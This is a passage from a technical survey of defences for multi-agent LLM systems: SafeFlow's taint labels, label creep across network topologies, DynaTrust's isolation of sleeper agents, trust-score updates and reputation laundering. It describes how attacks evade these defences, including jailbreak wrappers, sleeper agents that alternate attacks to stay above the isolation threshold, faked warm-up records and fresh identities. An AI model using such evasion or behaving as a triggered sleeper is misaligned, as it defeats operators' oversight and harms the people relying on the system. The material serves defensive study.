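The design limits the damage from a wrong answer. The model can choose only from the registered labels, and it can't remove a label or approve an action. If the model and the pattern matcher assign different labels, SafeFlow keeps both sets. An unrecognised label leaves the action on hold. Most of these precautions deal with a model that adds a wrong label or recommends release. They help less when the model misses something. If neither the model nor the other detectors recognise a credential, the credential stays unlabelled and the final check finds no forbidden path.

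This is a weaker guarantee than FIDES provides. FIDES labels data by its source, while SafeFlow relies on a model to judge risk, and an attacker can try to word a request so that the model fails to detect it. SafeFlow also depends on complete logs. If the log doesn't connect the reading of a file to a later email, the check treats the two events as unrelated.

Dai and colleagues tested the model's part in the defence by planting text aimed at the model in retrieved documents. False claims of authorisation worked best, but they raised the attack success rate only from 12.7% to 15.4%. The share of risky actions that kept their original source label fell from 98.3% to 93.8%. Replacing the default model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with five others gave average attack success rates between 8.0% and 12.0%, so the result doesn't depend on one particular model.

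### Results on four benchmarks

Dai and colleagues took 110 harmful tasks from each of four benchmarks and ran them with and without SafeFlow. They also ran harmless tasks to see how much ordinary work the defence would prevent. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Main threat | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, SafeFlow | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, SafeFlow | False positives, SafeFlow |
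|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | Prompt injection | 71.8 | 11.8 | 96.5 | 92.4 | 4.6 |
| AgentHarm | Unsafe tool use | 62.7 | 12.7 | 94.8 | 90.1 | 6.1 |
| RedCode | Risky code | 68.2 | 9.1 | 93.6 | 88.9 | 7.2 |
| SafeArena | Harmful web browsing | 74.6 | 17.3 | 95.2 | 90.8 | 5.6 |
| Average | | 69.3 | 12.7 | 95.0 | 90.6 | 5.9 |

With SafeFlow, successful attacks fell from 305 to 56 out of 440, but task completion dropped by about four points and the average false positive rate rose from 1.4% to 5.9%. SafeFlow also added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. Those two averages come from attacks only, whereas most of the overhead at a real company would fall on harmless jobs.

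SafeFlow reconstructed an average of 1.3 nodes for the attacks that got through, compared with 3.2 for the attacks it blocked. This suggests that for many of the attacks it missed, it never reconstructed the path.

Disguising the request made attacks more successful. Dai and colleagues wrapped the tasks in four known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's safety training. Against SafeFlow, translating the request into other languages succeeded 19.1% of the time and the strongest method, JailBroken, 32.3%, compared with 74.1% and 85.5% without a defence. Attacks designed to hide the labels, split the job further or mask the tool and its target succeeded 20.9% to 24.5% of the time. An attacker who knows how SafeFlow works can therefore nearly double the usual success rate, even before trying many variations.

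SafeFlow did better than three other defences, the best of which, GuardAgent, let through 27.5% of attacks. GuardAgent checks the prompt and the pending action but doesn't use the record of what passed between agents. Dai and colleagues attribute SafeFlow's advantage to that record, but their breakdown gives this only limited support. On ASB, SafeFlow let through 25.8 points fewer attacks than GuardAgent when the whole dangerous path was visible in one place, and 27.0 points fewer when it emerged only across agents. On the other three benchmarks, the advantage was also only one to two points larger for attacks spread across agents. Another part of the design probably explains much of the gap, perhaps the holding back of every dangerous action until a rule allows it.

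Fewer attacks succeed against SafeFlow when it can use evidence from other steps. When the model had access only to the records at one node, 25.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.4% when it had access to everything upstream. Letting only three of the seven labels pass between agents raised the rate to 22.8%. Using more labels lowered the rate, from 22.1% with four labels to 8.9% with 14, but false positives rose from 5.4% to 7.4%.

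### How a hub spreads a label

Label creep does fairly little harm in SafeFlow because its labels block only a few kinds of action. SafeFlow also builds a new graph for each request, and the workflows in the tests had only 3 to 10 nodes. An agent that remembers earlier work can keep accumulating labels across requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end point "label explosion", in which every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

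*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines how much label creep a designer can prevent by arranging the agents well. Its simulation has two labels, low and high sensitivity. An agent's label becomes high if it calls a sensitive tool, receives high-sensitivity material, or merely relays such material between two other agents. The agent keeps the high label for the rest of the task because the simulation has no declassification.

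To see why relaying matters, suppose the invoice company has four agents with two unrelated jobs. A pricing agent reads the secret price ceiling, and an offer agent uses it to draft a bid. A calendar agent reads the public delivery dates, and a web agent posts them on the company's site. In one version the agents in each pair talk directly, and in the other all messages go through a hub.

| Step | Label with direct links | Label with a hub |
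|---|---|---|
| 1. Pricing agent reads the price ceiling | High | High |
| 2. Offer agent drafts the bid | High | High, and the hub becomes high |
| 3. Calendar agent reads the delivery dates | Low | Low |
| 4. Web agent posts the dates | Low | High |
| Share of steps with a high label | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In the hub version, the system would refuse to post delivery dates that were public all along. The hub had seen the price ceiling, so everything it passed on afterwards got the high label, even though nobody sent the ceiling to the web agent.

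The order of work matters too. If the web agent posts the dates before the bid goes through the hub, the hub adds no high-label steps. The bid comes before the post in three of the six possible orders. Averaged over all six, the hub raises the share of high-label steps from 50% to 62.5%.

The hub picks up the label only because it takes the message into its own context. A designer could have it forward a variable name instead, as FIDES does inside one agent, and then the hub's label would not need to become high. This works for simple forwarding, but many hubs have to read messages to decide what happens next.

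### The simulation

Gregory and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls and random dependencies between them. They assigned the tools randomly to five agents and ran each task in up to 10,000 different orders. The networks were a mesh (every agent linked to every other), a ring, a star with a central hub, a hierarchy with two managers and a supervisor, and five random networks.

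Their measure of lost utility is the share of tool calls that either bring in the high label or run under it:

loss = high-sensitivity tool calls / all tool calls

Some loss is unavoidable, since a sensitive tool always counts. To separate out the part due to the network, they compared each one with an ideal network that has exactly the direct links the task needs:

excess loss = loss in this network − loss in the ideal network

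When four of the 20 tools were sensitive, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh matched the ideal network because every agent could reach every other agent directly. In a separate test with one sensitive tool, the excess loss grew as the number of tool calls per task increased from 4 to 20.

Networks with higher link density, the fraction of possible links that are present, almost always lost less. The Spearman rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96. Networks with longer average paths between agents tended to lose more, with a correlation of up to 0.87. These correlations come from only nine networks, and the denser ones also tended to have shorter paths, so they can't show which property matters more. The hub example suggests that both correlations arise because each additional agent on a path can pick up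 the label and keep it.

Adding agents also reduced the total loss. Five agents sharing 20 tool calls make four each on average, and one early sensitive call marks all of that agent's later calls. With 20 agents, each makes only one call on average, so there are fewer later calls to mark. But the gap between most of the sparse networks and the ideal grew, because the added agents needed others to relay their messages.

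Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents instead of scattering them lowered the total loss in every network. A company could do this by letting one banking agent handle all its financial records. But the gap between the sparse networks and the ideal grew, because even a well-isolated banking agent in a star network has to send its results through another agent.

### More links to watch

Even if a mesh loses the least, it connects every agent to every other, so the number of links grows much faster than in a star. A mesh of five agents has 10 links and a mesh of 20 has 190, whereas a star grows from 5 links to 20. Gregory and colleagues use the number of links as a rough measure of how much work enforcement takes, because the system has to check labels on each one.

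They suggest sparse random networks as a compromise. Including each possible link with a probability of 0.3 gives, on average, 70% fewer links than a mesh. However, they kept only networks in which every agent could reach every other, and the five-agent sample they tested at that setting had 7 of the 10 possible links, just 30% fewer than a mesh. Its good result therefore doesn't show that a really sparse network would do as well.

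Extra links can also leak secrets. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this with real language models and no taint labels. They gave one agent a document with made-up personal details and had another agent try to extract them over up to ten rounds of conversation. With six agents running Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 25.3% of the details in a fully connected network and 13.0% in a chain. Within the chain, an attacker next to the agent with the document recovered 21.8%, but one at the opposite end recovered only 1.3%.

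The models are old, and the size of the effect varied even among them, so today's rates could be quite different. GPT-4o leaked 4.5% in the full network and 2.2% in the chain, while GPT-4o-mini leaked about 4% in both.

Each intermediary can become tainted, which adds to label creep, but it also gives a secret another chance to get lost or filtered out. A mesh therefore makes sense only if the system checks every link. If a designer can't be sure that it does, the chain's extra label creep may be worth accepting.

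Gregory and colleagues ran no language model, so their results show how labels spread under fixed rules, not how well agents do their work. Their measure counts a high label as lost utility even when the policy would have allowed the action. For example, a high label on the offer agent's draft blocks nothing if the draft goes only to an employee who is allowed to see the price ceiling. The tasks and tool assignments were also random, unlike those of real teams. The ranking of the networks is probably more reliable than the point differences between them, but a trial with real workloads could change both.

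### Why some labels have to come down

Even the ideal network, which has the best possible arrangement of links, loses utility. In the four-agent example, the direct links saved the delivery dates, but the offer agent keeps its high label after drafting the bid. If its next job is to write a public notice, the system will treat the notice as sensitive. No choice of links changes this, because the agent did use the secret and nothing in the model can lower its label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agent systems need a safe way to declassify, and leave its design to future work.

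Part of the problem is that some labels shouldn't have spread at all. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with the inputs that ordinary programs insert into their prompts, and found that between 12% and 14% had no visible effect on the model's output. A plain join is therefore right about most inputs in a single call, but its mistakes can add up as one call feeds the next.

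Their tool, Sightline, uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. A model can attend to text without using it, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use. Its threshold is set so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of the inputs that mattered. Xu and colleagues tested it on recorded AgentDojo runs by an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B. It removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of real influences. An integrity policy using the remaining labels still blocked all 34 tool calls that would have carried out an attack.

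The limit on misses depends on future calls resembling the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker has an incentive to write something that doesn't. Even a perfect version of Sightline, or of the method by Siddiqui and colleagues, would leave the offer agent's label unchanged, because the price ceiling did influence the bid.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) deals with labels that are correct but block useful actions. Reading more data can't loosen such a label, so the system responds to a blocked action with a list of permitted remedies. One is an exception, granted by an authorized person or program, that covers a single call and leaves the conversation's label unchanged. Another is an approved transformation, such as a program that removes personal details from a text.

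APPA can also keep the conversation from picking up the label in the first place. The agent opens a temporary branch, which starts with the conversation's current label, and reads the untrusted page there. The branch can return a value in a form that the agent fixed in advance, such as a number or one item from a list, and the system discards the rest. This resembles the fixed-form answers in FIDES. A poisoned page can still make the branch return the wrong number, so whoever sets up the system has to decide whether to trust the answer.

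These remedies made a large difference on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote to test long jobs with accumulating labels. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the runs, compared with 56.5% without temporary branches and 35.0% without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded against any of the three versions. The benchmark favors APPA because its scenarios call for the kinds of recovery APPA offers, but the results show how much work can stop when a system can only block actions.

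Every such remedy needs someone or something with the authority to use it. APPA gives that authority to people, fixed rules or a second model, within limits set in advance. The SAFEFLOW protocol uses trust scores, and *PerMIT* relies on a user's confirmation or a community's endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that proof of origin could also help, such as a known maintainer's signature on a code change. But a signature, like a verified email address, doesn't show that the sender is reliable.

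## DynaTrust: cutting off agents whose trust score falls

DynaTrust, a defence from March 2026, scores agents instead of labelling data. It targets sleeper agents, which do good work and gain trust until a condition, called the trigger, sets off malicious behaviour. In the invoice pipeline, a sleeper summariser might copy every account number correctly until an invoice exceeds $50,000, then substitute the attacker's account.

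The trigger can be in an agent's instructions or in the weights of its model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists evidence that a model trained to write insecure code on a trigger can keep doing so after standard safety training. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that a backdoor in the weights causes no unusual behaviour before the trigger appears, and that monitoring can't recognise the triggered response unless the defender knows the trigger. The second claim seems too strong for openly harmful output, but it may well be true of output whose only fault is a wrong account number.

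### The graph, the judges and the threshold

DynaTrust represents a team as a graph. Each agent is a node with a trust score between 0 and 1, and a link joins agents that exchange messages. A small language model, the Fast Auditor, screens what the agents do. Ambiguous cases go to a panel of expert agents, whose votes DynaTrust weights by trust and confidence. DynaTrust uses the result in a Bayesian update of the agent's trust score. The update has inertia, so the score depends on the agent's history as well as the latest verdict.

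In the tests, DynaTrust isolated an agent when its score fell below 0.3. It first starts a clean replacement and connects it to the old agent's neighbours, then deletes every link to or from the old agent:

Vₜ₊₁ = (Vₜ \ {a}) ∪ {a′}

Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ \ {(u, v) : u = a or v = a}

Here V is the set of agents, E the set of links, a the isolated agent and a′ its replacement. The replacement lets the team keep working, but it avoids the original fault only if that fault lay in something the system didn't copy. A new agent running the same backdoored model would have the same trigger. The experiments avoided this problem because a separate model wrote the malicious text that the sleepers injected.

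### Security and useful work in the tests

DynaTrust's developers tested it on teams of agents writing code, using four frameworks (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev) with five models each. They included five ordinary programming problems for every adversarial trigger. The averages below are percentages.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
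| None | 0.0 | 85.4 | – |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8 | 66.5 | 15.3 |
| DynaTrust | 92.4 | 84.9 | 2.2 |

The first column excludes the attacks that the model refused by itself, about 7%. DynaTrust reports blocking more than 86% of attacks in every setting, but its detailed results show 85.4% for AutoGen with DeepSeek-V3. The highest figure was 99.0%. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately, averaged 48.7%.

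Immediate isolation removes an agent after a single failed check. It blocked 2.4 points more attacks than DynaTrust but completed 18.4 points fewer tasks, because honest agents also make mistakes and the judges sometimes misread good work. DynaTrust's tradeoff looks clearly better for a team writing code that will be tested later, but the choice is less obvious for an agent with access to a bank account.

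The developers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The ranges cover all 20 combinations of framework and model.

| Version | Attacks blocked (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Auditor only | 4.3–9.1 | 0.0–3.6 |
| Expert vote only | 28.5–49.5 | 9.8–22.1 |
| Everything except evolving trust scores | 75.2–88.2 | 3.9–10.5 |
| Full DynaTrust | 85.4–99.0 | 1.3–3.9 |

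Even without scores that evolve over time, DynaTrust blocked at least three quarters of attacks. Adding these scores raised the block rate by about 5 to 21 percentage points and more than halved false positives in 15 of the 20 combinations. Tracking an agent's history therefore improves security, but much of its value comes from wrongly flagging fewer honest agents.

About one item in six was an attack, which gave the trust score plenty of evidence. A sleeper agent that attacks once in a thousand tasks would leave much less. DynaTrust acknowledges that its vote assumes most experts are honest. A colluding group that dominates one subject could clear its own members.

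### How long a falling score takes

In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, a sleeper coder's trust score dropped sharply at several attacks, including those on turns 7 and 34, and recovered only partly in between. When the score fell to 0.226 on turn 69, DynaTrust replaced the agent. The replacement scored about 0.95 within three turns and blocked another attack on turn 89.

At least 62 turns therefore passed between the agent's first attack and its isolation. The developers regard this tolerance as a strength, and the drawbacks of immediate isolation support their view, but it also left the sleeper in the team for all of those turns.

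*DART* (2026), a system that keeps agents' reputations on a blockchain, uses an update that makes the cause of such delays easy to see:

ρₜ₊₁ = ηρₜ + (1 − η)(P − κΩ − μΨ), limited to the range 0 to 1

The old score ρₜ has weight η in the new score. P measures performance on the latest task, Ω is the agent's lifetime failure rate, and Ψ measures its recent anomalies. The constants κ and μ set the size of the two penalties.

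This example uses η = 0.8, a starting score of 0.95 and DynaTrust's threshold of 0.3, and it omits the penalties. P is 1 for a good act and 0 for a bad one.

| Behaviour | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Act 4 | Act 5 | Act 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every act bad | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Bad and good in turn | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

An agent that attacks every time makes six attacks before it is isolated. One that alternates between attacks and normal behaviour is never isolated, because its score settles into a cycle with a low point of 0.44. The penalties are meant to prevent this. If half of the agent's recent acts were anomalous (Ψ = 0.5), setting μ = 0.5 would lower that point to 0.19. A plain Beta score with no forgetting falls far more slowly. The summariser with 97 successes and one failure would need 227 more failures in a row for its score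 to fall below 0.3.

No setting of these constants prevents the first bad act, so some systems also examine the current answer before using it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of agents that debate a question and combine their answers. It estimates the quality and risk of each proposal and can reduce the proposal's weight no matter how good the agent's record is. In tests on programming tasks against agents that first build a reputation and then attack, it beat the best of seven other methods in five of eight conditions and tied in two, though the gains were only 1 to 3 percentage points.

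*When Agents Go Rogue* looks for malicious behaviour in a model's internal activations instead of its messages. Its detector scored an F1 of 0.94 against stealthy attacks, compared with 0.72 for methods based on the interaction graph. The detector requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting an agent usually won't have.

### Turning an agent's influence down

Isolation cuts a suspect agent off completely, whereas Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, reduce how much other agents rely on it. The researchers, from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the University of Vienna, studied groups that discuss a multiple-choice question over ten rounds, with one attacker who always defends a wrong answer.

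They describe the discussion with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for human groups:

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

Agent i's next belief combines its initial belief sᵢ, its current belief bᵢ(t), and its neighbours' beliefs, where the weight wᵢⱼ is agent i's trust in neighbour j. A high γ ties the agent to its initial belief, and a high α makes it slow to change its current one. If only the attacker is stubborn, every agent connected to it eventually adopts its answer, even agents that give it little weight. The model fitted the recorded beliefs of six LLMs well, with average R² values from 0.85 to 0.98.

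Suppose six agents, one of them an attacker, all talk to each other, and each honest agent ends up 80% guided by its peers and 20% by its initial belief. With equal trust, every peer has a weight of 0.2, and the formulas of Abedini and colleagues give the attacker 54% of the influence on the group's average opinion. Halving the attacker's weight to 0.1 reduces its influence to 40%.

In a star network with the attacker at the hub, its share is 83% regardless of its weight, because the other agents are connected only to the hub. In the experiments, attackers made 65% of initially correct answers wrong when they were at the hub, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% at the edge of a star. If the hub is compromised, replacing the agent, as DynaTrust does, makes more sense than trusting it less.

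The system's owner sets the weights by giving agents questions with known answers. In the "warm-up" version, each agent answers ten questions before the real work starts, and its weight is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a weight of 0.64. The owner attaches these weights to messages and tells agents to follow the trusted majority. An attacker can act as a sleeper by answering the warm-up questions correctly and lying afterwards. A third version keeps updating trust using a random 20% of later questions. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that the attacker turned wrong.

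| Model | No trust weights | Warm-up, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, sleeper | Warm-up and updates, sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Frozen scores led to much worse results than no scores, because the owner was telling honest agents to believe the attacker. Updating the scores undid most of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no trust weights. This is a worst case in which the attacker knows which questions are the warm-up, but it is still a strong reason not to let a good record override other evidence.

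### Messages that isolation leaves behind

DynaTrust's second equation removes links from turn t + 1 onwards. It doesn't change what the cut-off agent has already sent, which may now be in other agents' conversations, memories and files. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an unsafe fragment can become the starting point for another agent's work. The replacement agent may even receive the cut-off agent's bad code from another agent.

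Data labels could help find this material if each label were the set of agents that had contributed to the item. A new item's label would contain its author and every agent in the labels on its inputs. A label of "untrusted" alone would not identify the source.

| Item | Based on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The coder's own work | {coder} |
| Review | The function | {coder, reviewer} |
| Test suite | The function and the review | {coder, reviewer, tester} |
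| User guide | The customer's specification | {writer} |

When the coder's score collapses, the system can search for "coder", put the first three items on hold and leave the user guide alone. A text search for the malicious code might miss the test suite, which may not repeat any of it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with memory. When an agent summarises untrusted content in a note, the malicious wording and the source can disappear while the part that triggers an action survives. The proposed remedy stores the source, trust level and history of changes outside the note's text, and doesn't let summarising increase the note's authority.

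Label creep limits this kind of recall too. After 62 turns in a team whose members read each other's work, almost every item could have "coder" in its label. If labels named individual messages, the system could start the recall from the messages its judges flagged, but it would miss any attack the judges overlooked. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can also be lost when models paraphrase or combine text.

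*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends starting the clean-up by quarantining suspect material and recording its descendants, because deleting it first can destroy the evidence of where it went. Few systems seem ready for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that most records of origin are static logs, but rollback needs a record of what was derived from what. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found little reporting of tamper-protected logs, and a sleeper with write access could alter unprotected ones.

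*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares repair with simple removal. Its system records each agent's state in every round and the messages that agent used. A trained model traces suspicious paths through this record, and a second model classifies states as harmful or not. PropGuard then corrects the earliest harmful states and reruns everything that depended on them. In randomly connected teams, it protected the group's result in 83.3% of tasks under prompt injection, 96.7% under tool attacks and 93.3% under memory attacks. With pruning instead of repair, these rates fell to 76.7%, 86.7% and 85.0%.

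PropGuard acted after only three rounds, when there was little to rerun. It also relied on a model's judgement to find the harmful states, so taint labels would make the paths more reliable but would not show which messages were bad.

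## Reputation by skill, and how it can be faked

DynaTrust gives each agent one trust score for everything it does, whereas contextual reputation uses R(i | k), a separate score for agent i at each skill k. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied when separate scores help in choosing the right agent. They also found that an attacker with no ability at a task could get the top score for it by doing one easy job of another kind.

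### Borrowing evidence from related skills

An agent with 42 completed jobs may have done only two of the kind a customer needs, which is too few for a reliable separate score. Xia and Wang deal with this by letting jobs in related skills count for something:

R(i | k) ≈ Σ W(k, k′) n(i, k′) o(i, k′) / Σ W(k, k′) n(i, k′)

Both sums run over all skills k′. Agent i has done n(i, k′) jobs with skill k′, and its average result on them, from 0 to 1, is o(i, k′). The weight W(k, k′) sets how much each of those jobs counts towards skill k. It is 1 if k′ is k itself, β (between 0 and 1) if the two skills are related, and 0 if they are unrelated.

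Suppose an agent has checked bank details twice, once correctly, and 40 supplier addresses, 36 correctly. Its score for checking bank details depends heavily on the choice of β.

| Borrowing strength β | Calculation | Score for bank details |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate scores) | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | (1 + 3.6) / (2 + 4) | 0.77 |
| 1 (one pooled score) | (1 + 36) / (2 + 40) | 0.88 |

The method assumes that a program can check whether each job succeeded. No program can reliably check a summary or a translation, so scores for such skills, which Xia and Wang leave out, would have to rest on customers' ratings.

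They first simulated 12 agents with four skills, arranged in two groups of correlated skills. They measured regret, the average gap in true ability between the best agent for a task and the agent the system chose. When the agents differed a lot and had done only one job per skill, borrowing cut regret from 0.176 to 0.107 compared with fully separate scores.

The advantage mostly disappeared if any one of three conditions was missing. If the agents were similar, a single score worked well enough, because it averaged out the most noise and the agents specialised little. If each agent had done many jobs in every skill, its separate scores were already accurate. If the skills were uncorrelated, borrowing at a fixed strength made the choices slightly worse, because it mixed in irrelevant results. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 gave nearly all of the benefit. Higher values mainly helped a simulated attacker,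 so Xia and Wang used 0.1 afterwards.

### A small gain on real agents

To see whether real agents meet these conditions, Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. They compared 14 agents on the same 168 tasks and treated each task's main app as its skill. There were seven apps, including a phone, a notes app and the payment service Venmo.

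The best single agent had a mean score of 0.743. Choosing the best agent for each app raised the mean score to 0.784 and the share of tasks completed from 48.8% to 54.2%. For example, an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo was best at phone tasks, and one built on GPT-4o was best at Venmo payments.

| Tasks | Jobs per agent and skill | Correlation between skills | Gain in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
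| Difficulty level 1 only | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty level 2 only | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Difficulty level 3 only | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder challenge set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

Xia and Wang conclude that the gain shrinks as skills become more correlated, because the same agents then tend to be good at everything. But they chose the best agents and measured the gain on the same tasks. The agent with the highest score on an app can't do worse there than the best overall agent, so the gain could never be negative, even if every difference between agents were luck. Luck also matters more with fewer tasks to average over, and the three smallest sets show the largest gains. Choosing agents on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half would separate skill from luck.

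The agents also ran on older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3 70B. Current models would probably complete many more of these tasks, leaving less to gain from choosing agents well. Xia and Wang expect larger gains once markets fill up with specialised agents that have short records. That is plausible, but the AppWorld data can't confirm it.

### One easy job is enough

An agent can launder its reputation by earning trust at one skill and using it to get work at another. (Data laundering, in which content gains trust as agents relay it, is a separate problem.) The attacker needs an easy skill that the system considers related to the target skill. It does B jobs in the easy skill, with an average result of o, and none in the target skill. The pooling formula then has only one term on the top and one on the bottom:

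score for the target skill = βBo / βB = o

The borrowing strength β and the number of jobs B cancel out. The weight of 0.1 was meant to make borrowed evidence count for little, but it does so only when there is also direct evidence.

In the invoice company, the easy skill might be reading dates off invoices and the target skill checking bank details. With β = 0.1, the scores for checking bank details would be:

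| Agent | Bank details checked correctly | Dates read correctly | Score for bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 18 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 0.90 |
| Attacker with one job | None attempted | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| Attacker with 100 jobs | None attempted | 100 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Attacker with one job, after a failed check | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.09 |
| Attacker with 100 jobs, after a failed check | 0 of 1 | 100 of 100 | 0.91 |

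A system that picks the highest score would give the next bank-details check to an agent that has read one date. Nothing in the attacker's record is false, so verifying the record or having someone sign it wouldn't help.

Xia and Wang ran the attack on the AppWorld agents, with notes as the easy skill and the phone as the target. Results on the two apps had a correlation of 0.86 across agents, and choosing agents by skill gained 0.19 points on this pair, so a sensible operator would have wanted a separate score for each skill. The attack raised regret from 0 to 0.94. The attacker cannot do phone tasks, so 0.94 is presumably the full score the best honest agent would have earned on them.

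They report that the attack works when β is 0.05 or higher. Their algebra implies that any value above zero should be enough, so the threshold probably comes from the choice of values they tried.

The attack can also mislead an operator who is deciding whether to use separate scores. Xia and Wang propose a test that compares choosing agents by skill with always using the best overall agent. The attacker's perfect record on notes raises its overall average, which makes the single-score baseline look better than it is. If the test counts the attacker in that baseline, the measured benefit of separate scores falls from 0.19 to −0.06, and the operator might wrongly drop them.

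### Which defences work

Xia and Wang tested five defences, and only one reduced the regret.

| Defence | How it works | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Limits how many easy jobs can count | 0.94 |
| Cap on borrowing | Limits the total contribution from other skills | 0.94 |
| Adaptive borrowing | Sets each weight by the measured correlation between skills | 0.94 |
| Detection | Flags agents with a perfect easy record and no target record | 0.94 unless somebody acts on the flag |
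| Evidence gate | Refuses to borrow for an agent with no jobs in the target skill | 0 |

A rate limit, a cap and adaptive borrowing all fail because of the same cancellation. A rate limit reduces B, but one job is already enough. A cap shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction together. Adaptive borrowing multiplies β by the correlation, here 0.86, which also cancels. Adaptive borrowing was the safest option in the simulation, where it avoided the harm from borrowing between unrelated skills, but here the two skills are related among honest agents.

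Detection found every attacker with no false alarms, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform in a real market, because all 14 honest agents had attempted every task. An honest newcomer who has done well at notes and hasn't yet tried a phone task would match the attacker's profile exactly. The evidence gate has the same problem. It didn't affect honest agents in the tests because they all had direct records, but in a market it would withdraw borrowing from newcomers, who have the least evidence of their own.

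An attacker can get past the gate by deliberately failing a phone task, since even a failure counts as direct evidence. Its score is then βB / (βB + m), where m is the number of failures. With one failure on its record, the attacker needed 64 perfect notes jobs to win phone tasks again. With two or more failures, 64 were not enough.

Xia and Wang consider this a lot of work, but an automated agent may be able to do 64 easy jobs with little effort. The score depends only on the ratio of B to m, so an attacker with two failures would need at most 128 notes jobs. In the tests, the attacker always fails at the target skill. But an attacker that completes one phone task correctly has a perfect direct record, and the gate lets it through with a score of 1.

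Much of the weakness comes from the pooling formula's lack of a prior. Jøsang and Ismail's Beta score in effect starts every agent with one success and one failure. If the pooling formula did the same, the attacker in the invoice example would score 0.52 after reading one date, compared with 0.86 for the honest agent, and would need 52 perfect date readings to overtake it. A patient attacker could still do this, but its score would again depend on how many jobs it had done, so a rate limit would slow it down.

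The safest choice is not to borrow reputation from one skill for another. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, which also records how rigorously each result was checked. In their example, one agent has done 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, and another has done only 50 but has also passed 85% of 30 security audits under expert review. For a new audit, the system ignores both debugging records and prefers the second agent. This blocks the method that Xia and Wang's attacker used. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design, and they leave open how a new agent should get its first jobs, though they suggest restricted trial tasks or a larger deposit that the agent loses if it performs badly.

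### Fresh identities

In a running system, the attacker's first failed phone task would lower its score. If it had done only one notes job, the score would fall from 1 to 0.09, and it would get no more phone tasks. But it could return under a new name, do another easy job and win the next phone task. Xia and Wang tested a new identity with eight notes jobs, and it won the phone tasks just as the original attacker had.

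Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for people on the internet. If new identities are free, anyone can discard a bad reputation, so a community can't treat newcomers much better than known cheats. It can still sustain a lot of cooperation if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have a good record.

This hurts honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than paying dues. Their model has many players who meet at random, live for a limited time, can change identities, and occasionally make mistakes. The mistakes matter because without them a community could treat any sign of bad behaviour as deliberate.

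The cap in the invoice example treats newcomers like proven failures. One reason to accept this is that if a failed summariser can come back under a new name, the company can't safely trust a newcomer more than a proven failure unless it knows who is behind the name.

Charging for each new identity can remove the incentive to start again under a new one (Loiseau, 2016, in *Network Economics*). A public registry could do something similar by charging to register an agent or requiring proof of who owns it. Checking an applicant's resources, such as computing power or storage, is less effective. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the computer scientist John Douceur proved that such tests cannot prevent one party from posing as many. Some researchers still recommend them to limit the number of fake identities.

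### The impossibility theorem and its scope

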